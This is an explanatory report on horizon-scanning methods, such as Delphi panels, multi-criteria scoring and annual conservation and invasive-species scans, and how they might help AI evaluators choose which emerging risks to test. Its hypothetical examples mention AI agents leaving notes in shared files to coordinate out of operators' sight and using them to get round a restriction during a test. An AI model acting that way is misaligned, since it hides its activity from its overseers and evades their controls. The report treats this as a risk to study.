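# Horizon scanning methods for deciding which emerging AI risks to evaluate first

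## What a horizon scan is, and why AI risk evaluators need an order of work

Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of possible threats and opportunities that produces a short list of issues to investigate. Conservation scientists and health agencies use it to decide where to look while evidence is still limited. People who test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face a similar problem because there are more possible dangers than they can examine.

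Even by a cautious count, there are hundreds of AI risks that evaluators could examine. In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reported more than 1,700 catalogued AI risks, though the entries come from dozens of separate classifications and many presumably overlap.

Testing properly for even one risk takes skilled people, time and the cooperation of the company that owns the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what an outside evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. With the shallowest access, evaluators can only send the model questions and read the answers. Deeper access lets them inspect its internal workings or train it further, which sometimes reveals abilities that questioning misses. The European Union's Code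 of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only the obvious problems. They fall back on public benchmarks and existing prompts because they have no time to design a new test or rerun one that failed.

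If a test for an unfamiliar danger takes longer to build than the access window lasts, evaluators must decide whether to build it before the model arrives, on weak evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also starts from the premise that resources and attention are scarce. It sorts risk situations by urgency and potential consequences, with regular review because capabilities spread and safeguards improve. This is a sensible first step, but it doesn't settle who should judge the urgency of a risk that nobody has yet seen, or what evidence they should use.

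### Scanning and its neighbours

A scan works from signals. A signal is a single early piece of evidence that something may be emerging, such as a laboratory result, an odd line in a test log or a complaint on a developers' forum. *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning* (Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues, 2012) draws on a European scanning project called SESTI and describes an emerging issue as what appears when several weak signals combine. It reserves the term "wild card" for a sudden, improbable event with a large impact.

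Forecasting differs from horizon scanning. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, describes foresight, which includes scanning, as exploring the range of futures that may emerge, while forecasters make predictions from past and present data. In practice, a forecaster assigns a probability to a stated event. *Trouble on the horizon* (Hulme, 2024), a review of ways to anticipate invasive species, gives the example of foot and mouth disease establishing itself in New Zealand's livestock by 31 December 2025. Anyone can check after that date whether the event happened, but someone has to think of the event before a forecaster can estimate its probability.

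Risk assessment means estimating the size of a known danger. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a limit makes sense only when engineers know which failure they are counting. Surveillance means watching for a known danger. Hulme describes a system that the European Food Safety Authority set up in 2017, which monitors more than 12,000 sources in 72 languages. It looks for mentions of over 1,000 targeted plant pests and will not flag a pest that is not on that list.

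In practice, people define horizon scanning differently. Hulme objects that researchers who rank known invasive species misuse the term, which he reserves for emerging issues at the margins of current thinking. Amanatidou and colleagues use a wider definition that also includes persistent problems and trends. Under the strict definition, familiar names are less likely to crowd out the search for unfamiliar things. The wider definition is closer to how many practitioners use the term, and it has the advantage that if a list names species or diseases, someone can later check which of them appeared.

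### Exploratory and issue-centred scanning

Horizon scanning can be exploratory or issue-centred. In exploratory scanning, scanners begin with a field, such as energy or health, but no particular issue in mind. They collect observations from many sources and group them until an issue takes shape. In issue-centred scanning, they begin with an existing story about the future, usually from an article that links present findings to a large later impact. They then look for further signals that support or contradict it. Amanatidou and colleagues compare the first approach to generating a hypothesis and the second to evaluating one.

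In a hypothetical case, an exploratory scanner reads test logs and incident reports without a list of issues to look for, and notices that three unconnected testers mention AI agents leaving notes for one another in shared files. An issue-centred scanner starts with the claim that agents will coordinate out of their operators' sight, and works out what evidence should be visible by next spring if the claim is right. The two approaches complement each other because the first scanner's discovery is the second's starting point.

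SESTI also tried two methods that failed. The project set up a wiki where experts could describe new issues, but abandoned it early because people sent links instead of writing entries. Its text-mining software picked out phrases that occurred often, which is nearly the opposite of what a search for unknown issues requires. Such software was crude in 2012, but *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* still used a panel of experts, on the grounds that automated searches depend on well-chosen keywords while people can pick up issues that have no keyword yet.

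### The usual steps

A scan begins with scoping, in which the organisers settle the question, the field, how far ahead to look, who takes part and who will use the answer. According to Hulme, published guidance recommends that a team of 10 to 20 experts look for issues that may emerge within 10 to 20 years. That horizon is poorly suited to AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress as plausible by 2030, so a scan meant to guide testing would have to look ahead by months or a few years and run more often.

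Next, the participants gather signals. For *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*, each of 18 experts put together up to five issues by canvassing colleagues and going through social media, news, podcasts, reports and recent papers. All the submitted issues make up the longlist. The organisers then merge duplicates, group related signals and drop anything outside the scope.

Each participant then privately scores every issue on criteria such as novelty, plausibility and potential impact. The group meets to discuss the highest-scoring issues, often after some members have checked the evidence for issues they did not propose. Hulme considers these discussions more important than the information the scanners retrieve. Participants then score the issues again in private, and those with the best scores form the shortlist, commonly 10 to 30 per cent of the longlist.

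The sequence varies by field. *Models of integrated care for older people with frailty* describes the sequence common in health care, where scanners detect signals, filter them, prioritise and assess what remains, and then publish the results and keep them up to date. This last step is easy to neglect in other fields. Comparing scans is also harder because, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out, the field has no standard guidance on reporting how scanners found, selected and prioritised their issues.

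The final step is to hand the shortlist to someone who can act on it, and even good work can be ignored at this point. Policy-makers at the SESTI workshops rated some issues as very important but doubted that anyone would take them up, because the issues did not match existing agendas. Timing adds to the problem, since decision-makers can dismiss an issue while the evidence is weak, and by the time it is strong, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

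### The Delphi method

Many scans take their scoring procedure from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts score anonymously, see the group's scores and reasons, and score again. In CSER's description, anyone who gives an extreme score must justify it.

Suppose three experts rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the agents' shared notes belong on a shortlist. In the first round they give 9, 4 and 3, so the median is 4. The facilitator sends everyone the scores and reasons without names. The expert who gave 9 has seen agents use such notes to get round a restriction during a test. The expert who gave 4 had assumed that operators record everything agents write. The expert who gave 3 knows of no harm from the notes so far. In the second round the scores are 8, 7 and 5, and the median rises to 7. The second expert went up three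 points because the assumption about recording turned out to be false. The third went up only two, since the absence of known harm is still a fair point.

Anonymity matters here because the 9 might have come from the panel's most famous member, and in an open meeting the other two might have followed that person's reputation instead of the evidence. Even with anonymity, scores can converge because people dislike standing apart, and three experts who share a mistake will confidently agree on it. CSER warns of groupthink even in well-run exercises and suggests secretly asking some participants to argue against the emerging consensus. A newer variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), drops the aim of consensus. Participants argue openly about their differences and then submit their final estimates anonymously.

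*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* acknowledges the criticism that Delphi can lend unjustified confidence to subjective judgements. In response, it cites evidence that structured methods improve group judgement, and a review of one long-term Delphi exercise in health whose results were accurate on 14 of 18 issues. That result is encouraging, but it covers only the issues the panel identified, not those it missed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has already applied Delphi to AI risks, with 272 experts.

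### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Delphi is a method for collecting people's scores, but it doesn't specify how to combine scores for different qualities. Many organisations do this with multi-criteria decision analysis, in which they score each option on several criteria, weight the criteria and combine the results into a ranking. The following example uses two invented risks and two criteria, each scored from 0 to 10.

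| | Severity | Likelihood | Equal weights | 40% severity, 60% likelihood | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 18 |
| Risk B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25 |

A ranks first when the weights are equal, but B overtakes it if the weight on severity falls below three sevenths (about 43 per cent). Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also puts B first, even though the scores themselves are unchanged. Hulme notes that the choice between adding and multiplying can greatly change how invasive species are ranked, and reports a general preference for multiplying. He prefers to plot likelihood against consequences so that readers can see both.

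The British government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends testing how far a ranking depends on the weights. It also describes "swing weighting", in which the weight of a criterion reflects the gap between the best and worst options on it. If the worst risk on a list would kill 9,000 people and the mildest 8,000, severity should get a small weight, however much everyone cares about deaths, because the risks barely differ on it. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method's suitability for decisions about frontier AI largely untested.

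### Three different orders

An AI evaluation tests or studies whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, or could cause a given harm. For example, evaluators might set a model a series of hacking tasks, or have specialists try to get past its safety restrictions. A high score on the hacking tasks shows what the model can do, but how much harm follows also depends on who has access to it and how good the defences are. This is why Ziosi and colleagues treat capability as only a proxy for risk. They add that some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, hardly show up in a model's performance. A risk can therefore rank near the top for importance even when there is little for a testing team to measure.

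Ranking issues by novelty gives yet another order. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* scored issues from 1 to 1,000. Well-known issues scored low, however serious they were, and only issues that were both little known and likely to matter scored high. That suits a scan meant to tell conservationists something new. An AI evaluator using the same scale would rank the risk of AI helping with biological weapons near the bottom, because that risk is well known in the field.

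A serious, well-known risk does not automatically deserve the next test either. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Once those safeguards are in place, repeating the same test is of little use unless the result could lead a company to change them, though testing whether the safeguards hold might be very useful. The most useful next test is one that evaluators can build in time and whose result is uncertain and would change what somebody does. The standard measure of this usefulness is the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the test is run first. Ratings of novelty and impact do not measure this, so an evaluator who uses a scan's shortlist as a testing schedule may spend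 a scarce week of access confirming what people already assumed.

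## The annual conservation scan and what became of its issues

Conservation scientists led by William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge have run the same horizon scan every year since 2009. Each scan selects 15 issues that could affect biodiversity over roughly the next decade. The organisers also look back at issues from ten years earlier to see what became of them.

The scan grew out of conservationists' failure to anticipate the environmental harm from biofuels. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that President George Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels in his 2006 State of the Union address, and that the European Union followed with similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed this harm, which became clear only much later. Sutherland thought they could have foreseen it if anyone had been looking. Other researchers have since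 adopted the approach for invasive species, Antarctic research and biological engineering.

### From 96 submissions to 15 issues

For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues wanted issues that were largely unknown and might affect conservation in the next 5 to 10 years. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policy-makers each submitted two to five issues, drawing on their own research and canvassing other people by email, on social media and in conversation. The organisers estimate that they consulted about 700 people in all. They counted an email or post to a large audience as one contact unless more than one person replied, so the figure does not include everyone who merely saw a request.

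Canvassing people outside the panel produced five of the final 15 issues. One concerned military drones in Ukraine, which trail kilometres of plastic fibre-optic cable so that the enemy cannot jam their signal. Operators usually abandon the cable, and enough has now built up along the front line to kill birds and wild mammals. Another concerned weight-loss drugs. If people who take them keep eating less beef, farmers may clear less land for pasture.

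The panel submitted 96 issues. The organisers set aside six about current shifts in funding as outside the scope and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, which left 88. Each participant then privately gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact. The organisers randomly gave each participant one of three differently ordered lists, so that fatigue would not affect the same issues for everyone.

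Next, the organisers turned each participant's scores into ranks from 1 to 88. They then merged another pair of similar issues and replaced two issues with the next in rank, one because it raised ethical concerns and the other because an earlier scan had covered it. Three issues counted as too well known because more than 55 per cent of participants had heard of them. Participants could argue for keeping a well-known issue or bringing back one ranked below 37th, and they retained one. That left 35 issues for discussion.

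Before the workshop, each participant researched four or five issues that others had submitted, so every issue had about three or four readers with no stake in it. The group met in September 2025, 23 in person and three online. They discussed the issues in turn and scored each one again, from 1 to 1,000, right after discussing it. The organisers waited until the end of the workshop to convert the new scores to ranks and reveal the 15 issues with the best medians, so nobody could see the standings earlier and adjust a late score to help a favourite.

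While preparing for the workshop, the organisers discovered that generative AI had produced two of the submissions. They kept both but examined them more closely than the rest, and neither reached the final 15. This is weak evidence about whether AI can find good issues. If the two had been neither better nor worse than the other issues at the workshop, both would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing the final 15, and the extra scrutiny can only have raised that chance. Their reaching the workshop is more interesting, because the panel had presumably ranked them fairly high based on their written summaries.

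In 2019, Sutherland and Ockendon put the scan's total annual budget at £9,000 and said they often spent less. By their account, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council had received ten papers and some related work for about £60,000. Divided among the 28 core participants in *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019*, the annual budget comes to about £320 each. That can hardly cover their working time, so their employers presumably bear most of the real cost.

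### How the scoring changed

The first scan used a simpler score. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, Sutherland, Clout and colleagues had 23 participants score 61 issues from 1 to 10. As in later editions, an issue scored high only if it was both poorly known and potentially important. The organisers selected the 15 issues with the highest mean scores, then replaced one with the next highest after an email discussion.

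Averaging raw scores gives more influence to people who use the whole scale. Suppose two participants score issue P at 6 and issue Q at 5, while a third gives P a 1 and Q a 10. Q has the higher mean, 6.7 against 4.3, although two of the three people preferred P. If the organisers first convert each person's scores to ranks, P comes out ahead, because it has two first places to Q's one. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues used this method in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2015*. Participants scored issues from 1 to 1,000, and the organisers ranked the issues separately for each participant and averaged the ranks. The organisers later replaced the mean with the median, which Sutherland and Ockendon describe as a way to reduce bias. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues used nearly the same procedure in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* as in the 2026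 edition.

| Edition | Participants | Issues scored | Scale | Measure used for the final list | Issues discussed | Issues rescued by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 23 | 61 | 1–10 | Mean score | 41 | 6 |
| 2015 | 18 | 83 | 1–1,000 | Mean rank | 36 | 1 |
| 2025 | 32 | 92 | 1–1,000 | Median rank | 36 | 0 |
| 2026 | 26 | 88 | 1–1,000 | Median rank | 35 | 1 |

Participants still give each issue a single score for novelty and impact together, as they did on the first scale. A score of 200 might therefore mean a familiar issue with catastrophic impact or an obscure one with trivial impact. Multi-criteria decision analysis would have participants score novelty and impact separately and agree on how to weight them. In the scan, each participant weights them privately, so two people who agree completely about an issue's novelty and impact may still give it very different scores.

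### What a median does to minority alarm

The median is the middle value when all the ranks stand in order. Suppose five people rank two issues, with 1 as the top rank:

| | Ranks from five scorers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A | 3, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 40 | 28.6 |
| Issue B | 20, 22, 25, 28, 30 | 25 | 25.0 |

B wins on both the median and the mean, although nobody ranked it in the top 19 and two people ranked A in the top five. The gap between the means is much smaller than the gap between the medians, and a modest change would reverse it. If the three sceptics had ranked A at 30, 32 and 35, its mean would have been 21 and A would have come first on that measure. Its median would have been 30, still behind B's.

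The median doesn't depend on how strongly the two alarmed scorers feel. A's median would have stayed at 40 whether they had ranked it first and second or 38th and 39th. In a panel of 26, the median is halfway between the 13th and 14th ranks when they are sorted in order, so even if twelve people ranked an issue first, the other fourteen could keep it off the list.

Most participants have submitted issues of their own, and under a mean, one of them could lift a favourite issue by scoring it at the top and its rivals at the bottom. This tactic has almost no effect on a median. But the organisers cannot tell from the ranks whether a lone high score comes from an enthusiast or from the one person who has seen the evidence.

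The workshop is meant to resolve this. If the two people who fear A can explain why, some of the others should change their minds before the final vote. But this works only for evidence that people can share. An AI tester who had seen something alarming under a confidentiality agreement could cast one vote but couldn't tell the others the reason for it.

The rule that lets participants rescue a low-ranked issue also protects minority views to some extent. Participants used it six times in the first scan, but only twice in the three later editions in the table. It applies only before the workshop, so an issue that divides the panel in the final vote cannot be rescued this way.

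### The novelty filter

Panels tend to favour important issues that everybody already knows, and the question about familiarity is meant to prevent this. In the 2025 edition, if more than 55 per cent of participants knew an issue, the organisers asked its submitter for a sentence on what was new about it. A year later they treated three such issues as too well known unless participants made a case for keeping them. With 26 participants, an issue passes if 14 have heard of it and fails if 15 have, so one person's memory can decide the result, but the rule at least spares the group an argument about what counts as new.

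The scan leaves out problems that are already widely discussed, and these can be very large. Sutherland and colleagues concede that readers may be surprised to find nothing on the 2026 list about recent changes in funding priorities, at a time of record cuts to science and development aid. They explain that the cuts do not qualify because they are already happening and widely discussed, though they also describe how the loss of field data could make conservationists rely more on satellites just as several satellite programmes are ending. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) points out that such pressures affect what becomes of every issue on the list. It would therefore be a serious mistake to read the 15 issues as the 15 biggest threats to wildlife.

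An old subject can still qualify if something about it has changed, because the organisers accept issues that represent a significant step-change in impact as well as wholly new ones. For example, conservationists have known for many years that deep-sea mining threatens marine life, but the 2026 list includes its possible effects on microbes that live around mineral deposits on the seabed. The filter still leaves out well-known dangers that are simply continuing to get worse, so anyone who borrows it needs a second list for familiar dangers.

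### The review of the first list

Ten years after the first scan, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues reviewed its 15 issues in *Ten Years On* (2019). They briefly summarized how each issue had developed, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it in the years before and after the scan, and used a Delphi-style scoring process to judge how much its importance had changed.

| Development since 2009 | Issues |
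|---|---|
| Major increase in importance | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five issues that grew most included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. One issue that did not grow, according to Sutherland and Ockendon, was changes in denitrifying bacteria, the microbes that turn nitrogen pollution into harmless gas. In 2009 there was evidence that the sediment in one American estuary, Narragansett Bay, had switched from removing nitrogen to adding it, and the panel thought the same might be happening elsewhere. Sutherland and Ockendon also write that almost all the issues have increased in importance, but one in five had not emerged.

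Article counts are the most objective of the three measures, but they measure attention. Synthetic meat was listed because it might spare farmland, and journalists can write a great deal about it before people eat enough of it to spare any. The short reviews and the Delphi scores come closer to measuring actual effects, but they depend on the judgement of the reviewers and scorers.

The organisers could also draw on a survey they had begun soon after the first scan. In *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, twelve conservation organisations rated each of the 15 issues for its impact on their work and for how urgently they should consider it. They also named triggers, which are developments that would make them change those ratings. A trigger lets an organisation set an issue aside for now without forgetting about it, which seems more useful than a score alone.

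In that first survey, about three quarters of the organisations had not heard of microplastics, over half had not heard of synthetic meat, and nearly a third did not know about collecting data with phones. These figures are good evidence that the list included issues that were new to the people it was meant to help. When Sutherland and colleagues repeated the survey in 2018, awareness of most issues had grown. The share of organisations working on an issue had risen for nine of the 15 and fallen for six.

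Sutherland and colleagues also examined ten years of scans and found little evidence that participants' expertise had steered the choice of topics. This is reassuring, because specialists might be expected to favour topics from their own fields. Canvassing hundreds of outsiders may help to explain the result.

Comparing the panel members' specialisms with their topics will not reveal a gap if nobody on the panel understands a field. Sutherland and Ockendon admit that they have struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies. The panel is also weighted heavily towards Britain, where 19 of the 26 participants in the 2026 edition gave their address. The participants consulted about 700 people, of whom just over a tenth came from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

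### Superintelligence, Arctic fishing and four other issues from 2016

The 2026 edition includes a shorter review of the list from ten years before. *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* (Ockendon, Broad and colleagues, 2015) presented 15 issues, and Sutherland and colleagues return to six of them. They do not explain why they chose those six, so readers cannot estimate a general success rate from them.

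One of the six was artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The 2016 panel pointed to its potential applications and questioned how environmental considerations were being addressed. The organisers now single it out as an issue that has developed rapidly. They cite conservationists' use of AI to identify species, process images and sound recordings, analyse data and draw maps. They worry that money will go to large organisations that can do research remotely, to the detriment of local knowledge and field skills.

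AI has plainly advanced very fast since 2016, and the panel deserves credit for raising it when few conservationists were thinking about it. But software that recognises a bird by its song is not superintelligence, and the same evidence would have earned the panel as much credit if it had listed ordinary image recognition. Without a statement from 2016 of exactly what the panel expected, nobody can say how much of the forecast came true.

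Sutherland and colleagues assess the testosterone issue even more loosely. The concern in 2016 was that concentrations of the hormone might be rising in rivers and seas. In the look back, they report that more people are taking testosterone and that even low concentrations can affect aquatic life, but they give no figures showing whether concentrations in the water have risen.

The other three issues were opportunities, and the organisers report that all of them developed. China's "ecological civilisation" policies led to protected zones that covered 0.61 million square kilometres in 15 provinces by 2018, with plans for at least 3.15 million. Microphones that listen for illegal logging and hunting have improved quickly. Analysing the recordings was the main worry in 2016, and AI has made it easier. Satellite tracking of ships has also expanded and, combined with radar and optical images,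 now lets researchers follow vessels as short as 15 metres. These are clearer successes than the first two issues, though readers have only the organisers' word for how much conservation has gained from them.

The sixth issue is the hardest to score. In 2016 the panel warned that as climate change melted the sea ice, fishing fleets might move into the central Arctic Ocean, where nobody regulated them. An agreement that took effect in 2021 bars unregulated fishing there for at least 16 years. Its signatories are Canada, Iceland, Denmark, Norway, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Mongabay describes the danger as partially averted, which seems right, because the ice is still retreating and the ban may lapse.

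A simple count would unfairly class Arctic fishing as a false alarm, meaning a listed issue that did not materialise, even though governments took the danger seriously enough to write a treaty about it. It would also be hasty to call it a success for the scan, because Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it afterwards. Any audit of a scan will need a rule for warnings that lead people to prevent the problem.

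### Whether a listing changes anything

The organisers have long been cautious about their influence. In the 2015 edition, Sutherland and colleagues mention two cases in which policy followed a listing, but they do not claim to have caused either decision. The first scan had included nanosilver, tiny particles added to clothes and household goods to kill microbes, and in 2014 a scientific committee of the European Commission published an opinion on its risks. The 2011 scan had covered nitrogen trifluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, and two years later it became the seventh gas in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for reporting emissions. They think their listings probably coincide with growing awareness of an issue rather than create it, because emerging trends tend to become visible from many sources at once.

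A later case supports the same conclusion. An earlier edition of the scan had raised electric pulse trawling, in which fishing boats use electric shocks to drive fish into their nets, and in January 2018 the European Parliament voted to ban it. According to *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019*, the speed of the vote may imply that researchers and European policy-makers already knew about the practice fairly well. If so, the panel had picked an issue that was new to conservationists but not to the people who could act on it. The vote had little immediate effect on the trawling.

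### How good is the record?

Outsiders with the same evidence might have reached a different total from 11 successes out of 15 for the first list. Eight of the nine people who wrote the 2019 review had also helped to choose that list, although they did report three issues that had not emerged and did not rely on their own scores alone. "Moderate" is also vague, and the first scan's entries do not specify what would count as moderate growth in, say, biochar, a kind of charcoal that farmers can add to soil to store carbon.

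There is also nothing to compare the total with, because the organisers give no base rate, which is the share of all candidate issues that materialise, whether listed or not. The 46 of 61 issues that the panel rejected in 2009 would make a natural comparison. The scoring and the workshop were worth the effort if only a handful of those have grown in importance. If most of them have, choosing 15 issues at random would have worked about as well.

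The review also does not count misses, meaning issues that materialised although the panel had not listed them, because it started from the 15 issues on the list. This is a strange gap, since the project began with a miss over biofuels. In the first scan, Sutherland and colleagues worked out when a scan might have caught that problem. Scanners could have noticed the technology itself decades earlier, the first commercial fuel crops, or the then-recent campaign to promote them. A similar history of the surprises since 2009 would be at least as informative as the fate of the listed issues.

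Another difficulty is that many issues were well under way when the panel listed them. Lionfish, venomous predators from the Indian and Pacific Oceans, first turned up off the eastern United States in 1992. By 2009 they had settled in most of the northern Caribbean, and in the Bahamas they were several times as dense as in their native Red Sea. Expecting the invasion to continue took less foresight than predicting it before it began would have. The lionfish entry is still easier to act on than a vague worry about invasive species, and Sutherland and Ockendon hold it up as a model because it is so specific.

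The 2026 list has similar entries. One is the drying of the world's soils, which lost more than 1,600 billion tonnes of water between 2000 and 2002. Another is the surface water of the Southern Ocean, which has been growing saltier since 2015 after decades of becoming fresher. Researchers had detected both changes only recently, so the panel could hardly have listed either much sooner. A scan of this kind picks up new evidence, which may arrive many years after a change begins.

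### Preparedness as the aim

In the first scan, Sutherland and colleagues wrote that they aimed to identify issues early enough for people to do research and develop policies, not to predict the future. They also accepted that their list might not contain the world's most important issues, and that a different team might have chosen differently. In the 2025 edition, Sutherland and colleagues expect that some issues will not develop as anticipated, because early notice gives people a chance to manage them. Mongabay describes the aim as preparedness rather than accuracy.

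The Arctic agreement shows why this defence is reasonable, since a panel that cared only about being right would have wanted the fishing fleets to arrive. But the organisers do not apply the defence consistently. In the highlights of the 2025 edition, they write that many of the issues on their lists "do indeed increase in importance". That is a claim about accuracy, so it raises the questions about judges, base rates and misses.

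Preparedness can also be measured, at least roughly. The closest measure is the survey of conservation organisations, which records whether they began working on an issue after the panel listed it. A fall in the number working on an issue is not necessarily bad, because it makes sense to stop when the issue has faded. But the survey has no comparison group of organisations that never saw the list, so it can't show whether the list prompted the work. By 2018, for example, organisations could easily have heard about microplastics without a horizon scan.

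The defence also depends on how much time a false alarm wastes. A conservation organisation that reads half a page about denitrifying bacteria and does nothing further has lost a few minutes, so for that reader a list of 15 issues is well worth having even if only five turn out to matter. AI evaluators who spend weeks building a test for each issue would waste far more time on the other ten, so they have a stronger reason to ask how accurate the list is.

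## Scans for invasive species, where arrivals can be counted

Invasive species are non-native organisms that spread and do harm. In 2013 a panel of scientists listed the species most likely to invade Great Britain over the following ten years. This list is easier to check than a list of broad conservation issues, because every item is a species whose arrival can be dated. Ten years later, some of the same scientists counted the arrivals.

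### From 591 species to a ranked list

*Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014) describes how the 28 participants divided into five groups, for plants, land invertebrates, freshwater invertebrates, vertebrates and marine species. Over three months, each group listed species that had not yet established a self-sustaining wild population in Britain. The groups ignored microorganisms and considered only harm to native wildlife, not to people or the economy. They looked at 591 species in all, more than half of them vertebrates.

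Each group then gave every species three scores from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) for its chances of arriving, becoming established and harming native biodiversity. Multiplying the three scores gave an overall score of up to 125.

The quagga mussel, a freshwater species from Eastern Europe, received 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, the only perfect score among the top 30. It had already settled in the Netherlands, which trades heavily with Britain and has a similar climate to much of England, and it travels in ships' ballast water and on pleasure boats. Where it becomes common, it filters so much water that it changes the plankton and can cause toxic blooms. The Asian hornet, which hunts honeybees and had been spreading through France since 2004, received 5 × 5 × 4 = 100.

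| Species | Arrival | Establishment | Harm | Product | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quagga mussel | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 | 1 |
| Asian hornet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 2–10 |
| Round goby (a fish) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 2–10 |
| Rough agar weed (a seaweed) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 21–30 |
| Oriental chestnut gall wasp | 3 | 5 | 3 | 45 | 21–30 |

Multiplying makes sense because a species has to arrive and establish before it can do harm. But the scores stand for verbal ratings rather than probabilities. If "very unlikely" means a 1 per cent chance and "very likely" means 90 per cent, a species that scores 1 for arrival should count for about a ninetieth as much as one that scores 5, but the formula counts it a fifth as much.

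The groups also dropped every species that scored below 3 on any question, which left 245. A species with a 2 for arrival and a 5 on every other question would have been dropped with a total score of 50, even though the gall wasp reached the top 30 with 45. This rule suits an agency preparing for probable invaders. It would work poorly for AI risks, because some of the dangers that worry people most are unlikely but catastrophic.

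Participants settled the final order at a two-day workshop in April 2013. The group leaders defended their scores to the other groups, and the participants reached agreement through open discussion and majority voting, using the scores only as a guide. They had meant to rank every species individually but soon gave up, so only the quagga mussel has an individual rank. The other 29 species in the top 30 are in three bands, and the rest of the list is unranked.

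### What had arrived by the end of 2022

In *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier study that had systematically tested such a scan. Where possible, the original group leaders used national databases and published literature to decide which species had arrived, and other experts then reviewed their decisions. Animals counted as having arrived once they entered the wild, but plants had to establish there, because botanists can rarely tell from a single visit whether a plant will persist.

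By December 2022, 31 of the 92 species on the list had arrived. The quagga mussel turned up in October 2014 and the Asian hornet in 2016. The round goby was the only top-ten species that had not arrived. The table groups the arrivals by the year they were reported or confirmed.

| Rank in 2013 | Species | Arrived 2013–16 | Arrived 2017–22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 9 (90%) |
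| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 (30%) |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 (40%) |
| 31–92 | 62 | 5 | 10 | 15 (24%) |
| All | 92 | 20 | 11 | 31 (34%) |

The ranking was most useful for the first few years. By the end of 2016, half of the top 30 had arrived, compared with 8 per cent of the other species. After that, one of the 15 remaining top-30 species arrived, while ten of the 57 others did. These numbers are small, and four of the ten are plants dated 2021 that may have been growing wild for some time before. Still, the panel seems to have been good at spotting species that were about to arrive and much worse at predicting arrivals over the rest of the decade.

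The workshop may have improved on the scores. Sixteen species tied with a product of 100, and the participants placed nine of them in the top ten and seven lower down. Eight of those nine arrived, compared with three of the other seven. With so few species, the difference could be due to chance.

Some of these successes were easy, however. People had recorded 19 of the 31 species in Britain before 2013, though none had established. One was the raccoon, and Roy and colleagues noted at the time that pet raccoons periodically escape. In a statistical model of the 92 species, Peyton and colleagues estimated a 52 per cent chance of arrival for those with an earlier British record and 23 per cent for those without. The first figure is almost the same as the 53 per cent of the top 30 that arrived. Looking up old records might therefore have predicted arrivals about as well as the panel's top 30,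 though not as well as its top ten. But the panel was also trying to judge harm, which can't be judged from old records of stray animals.

The panel also seems to have been overconfident. It gave 46 species the top score for arrival, "very likely", and 22 of them arrived. The list was also meant to predict which species would establish, and its record there is weaker. Of the 31 species that arrived, nine had established by the end of 2022, officials had eradicated three, and the other 19 had not formed a lasting population.

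Even when arrivals are dated, someone has to decide what counts as one. The 31 arrivals include a lionfish that someone sighted but nobody caught, so it may not have belonged to the species on the list. The audit lists the veined rapa whelk as a 2015 arrival, but in 2025 experts found no evidence of a self-sustaining population and treated it as not yet established. A resolution criterion, a rule written in advance for what counts as a forecast coming true, would have settled such cases.

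### Arrivals that were not on the list

Because British databases record new non-native species whether or not anyone predicted them, Peyton and colleagues could also count the species the scan missed. They found 112 arrivals that were not on the list, so the scan had predicted 31 of 143, or 22 per cent. That figure understates the scan's performance, because the panel was trying to list only harmful species and most newcomers do little damage. A quick review suggested that 24 of the 112 may be harmful and that another 22 are uncertain. Counting only the 24 as misses, the scan predicted 56 per cent of the arrivals that mattered. This falls to 40 per cent if the 22 uncertain species are also counted.

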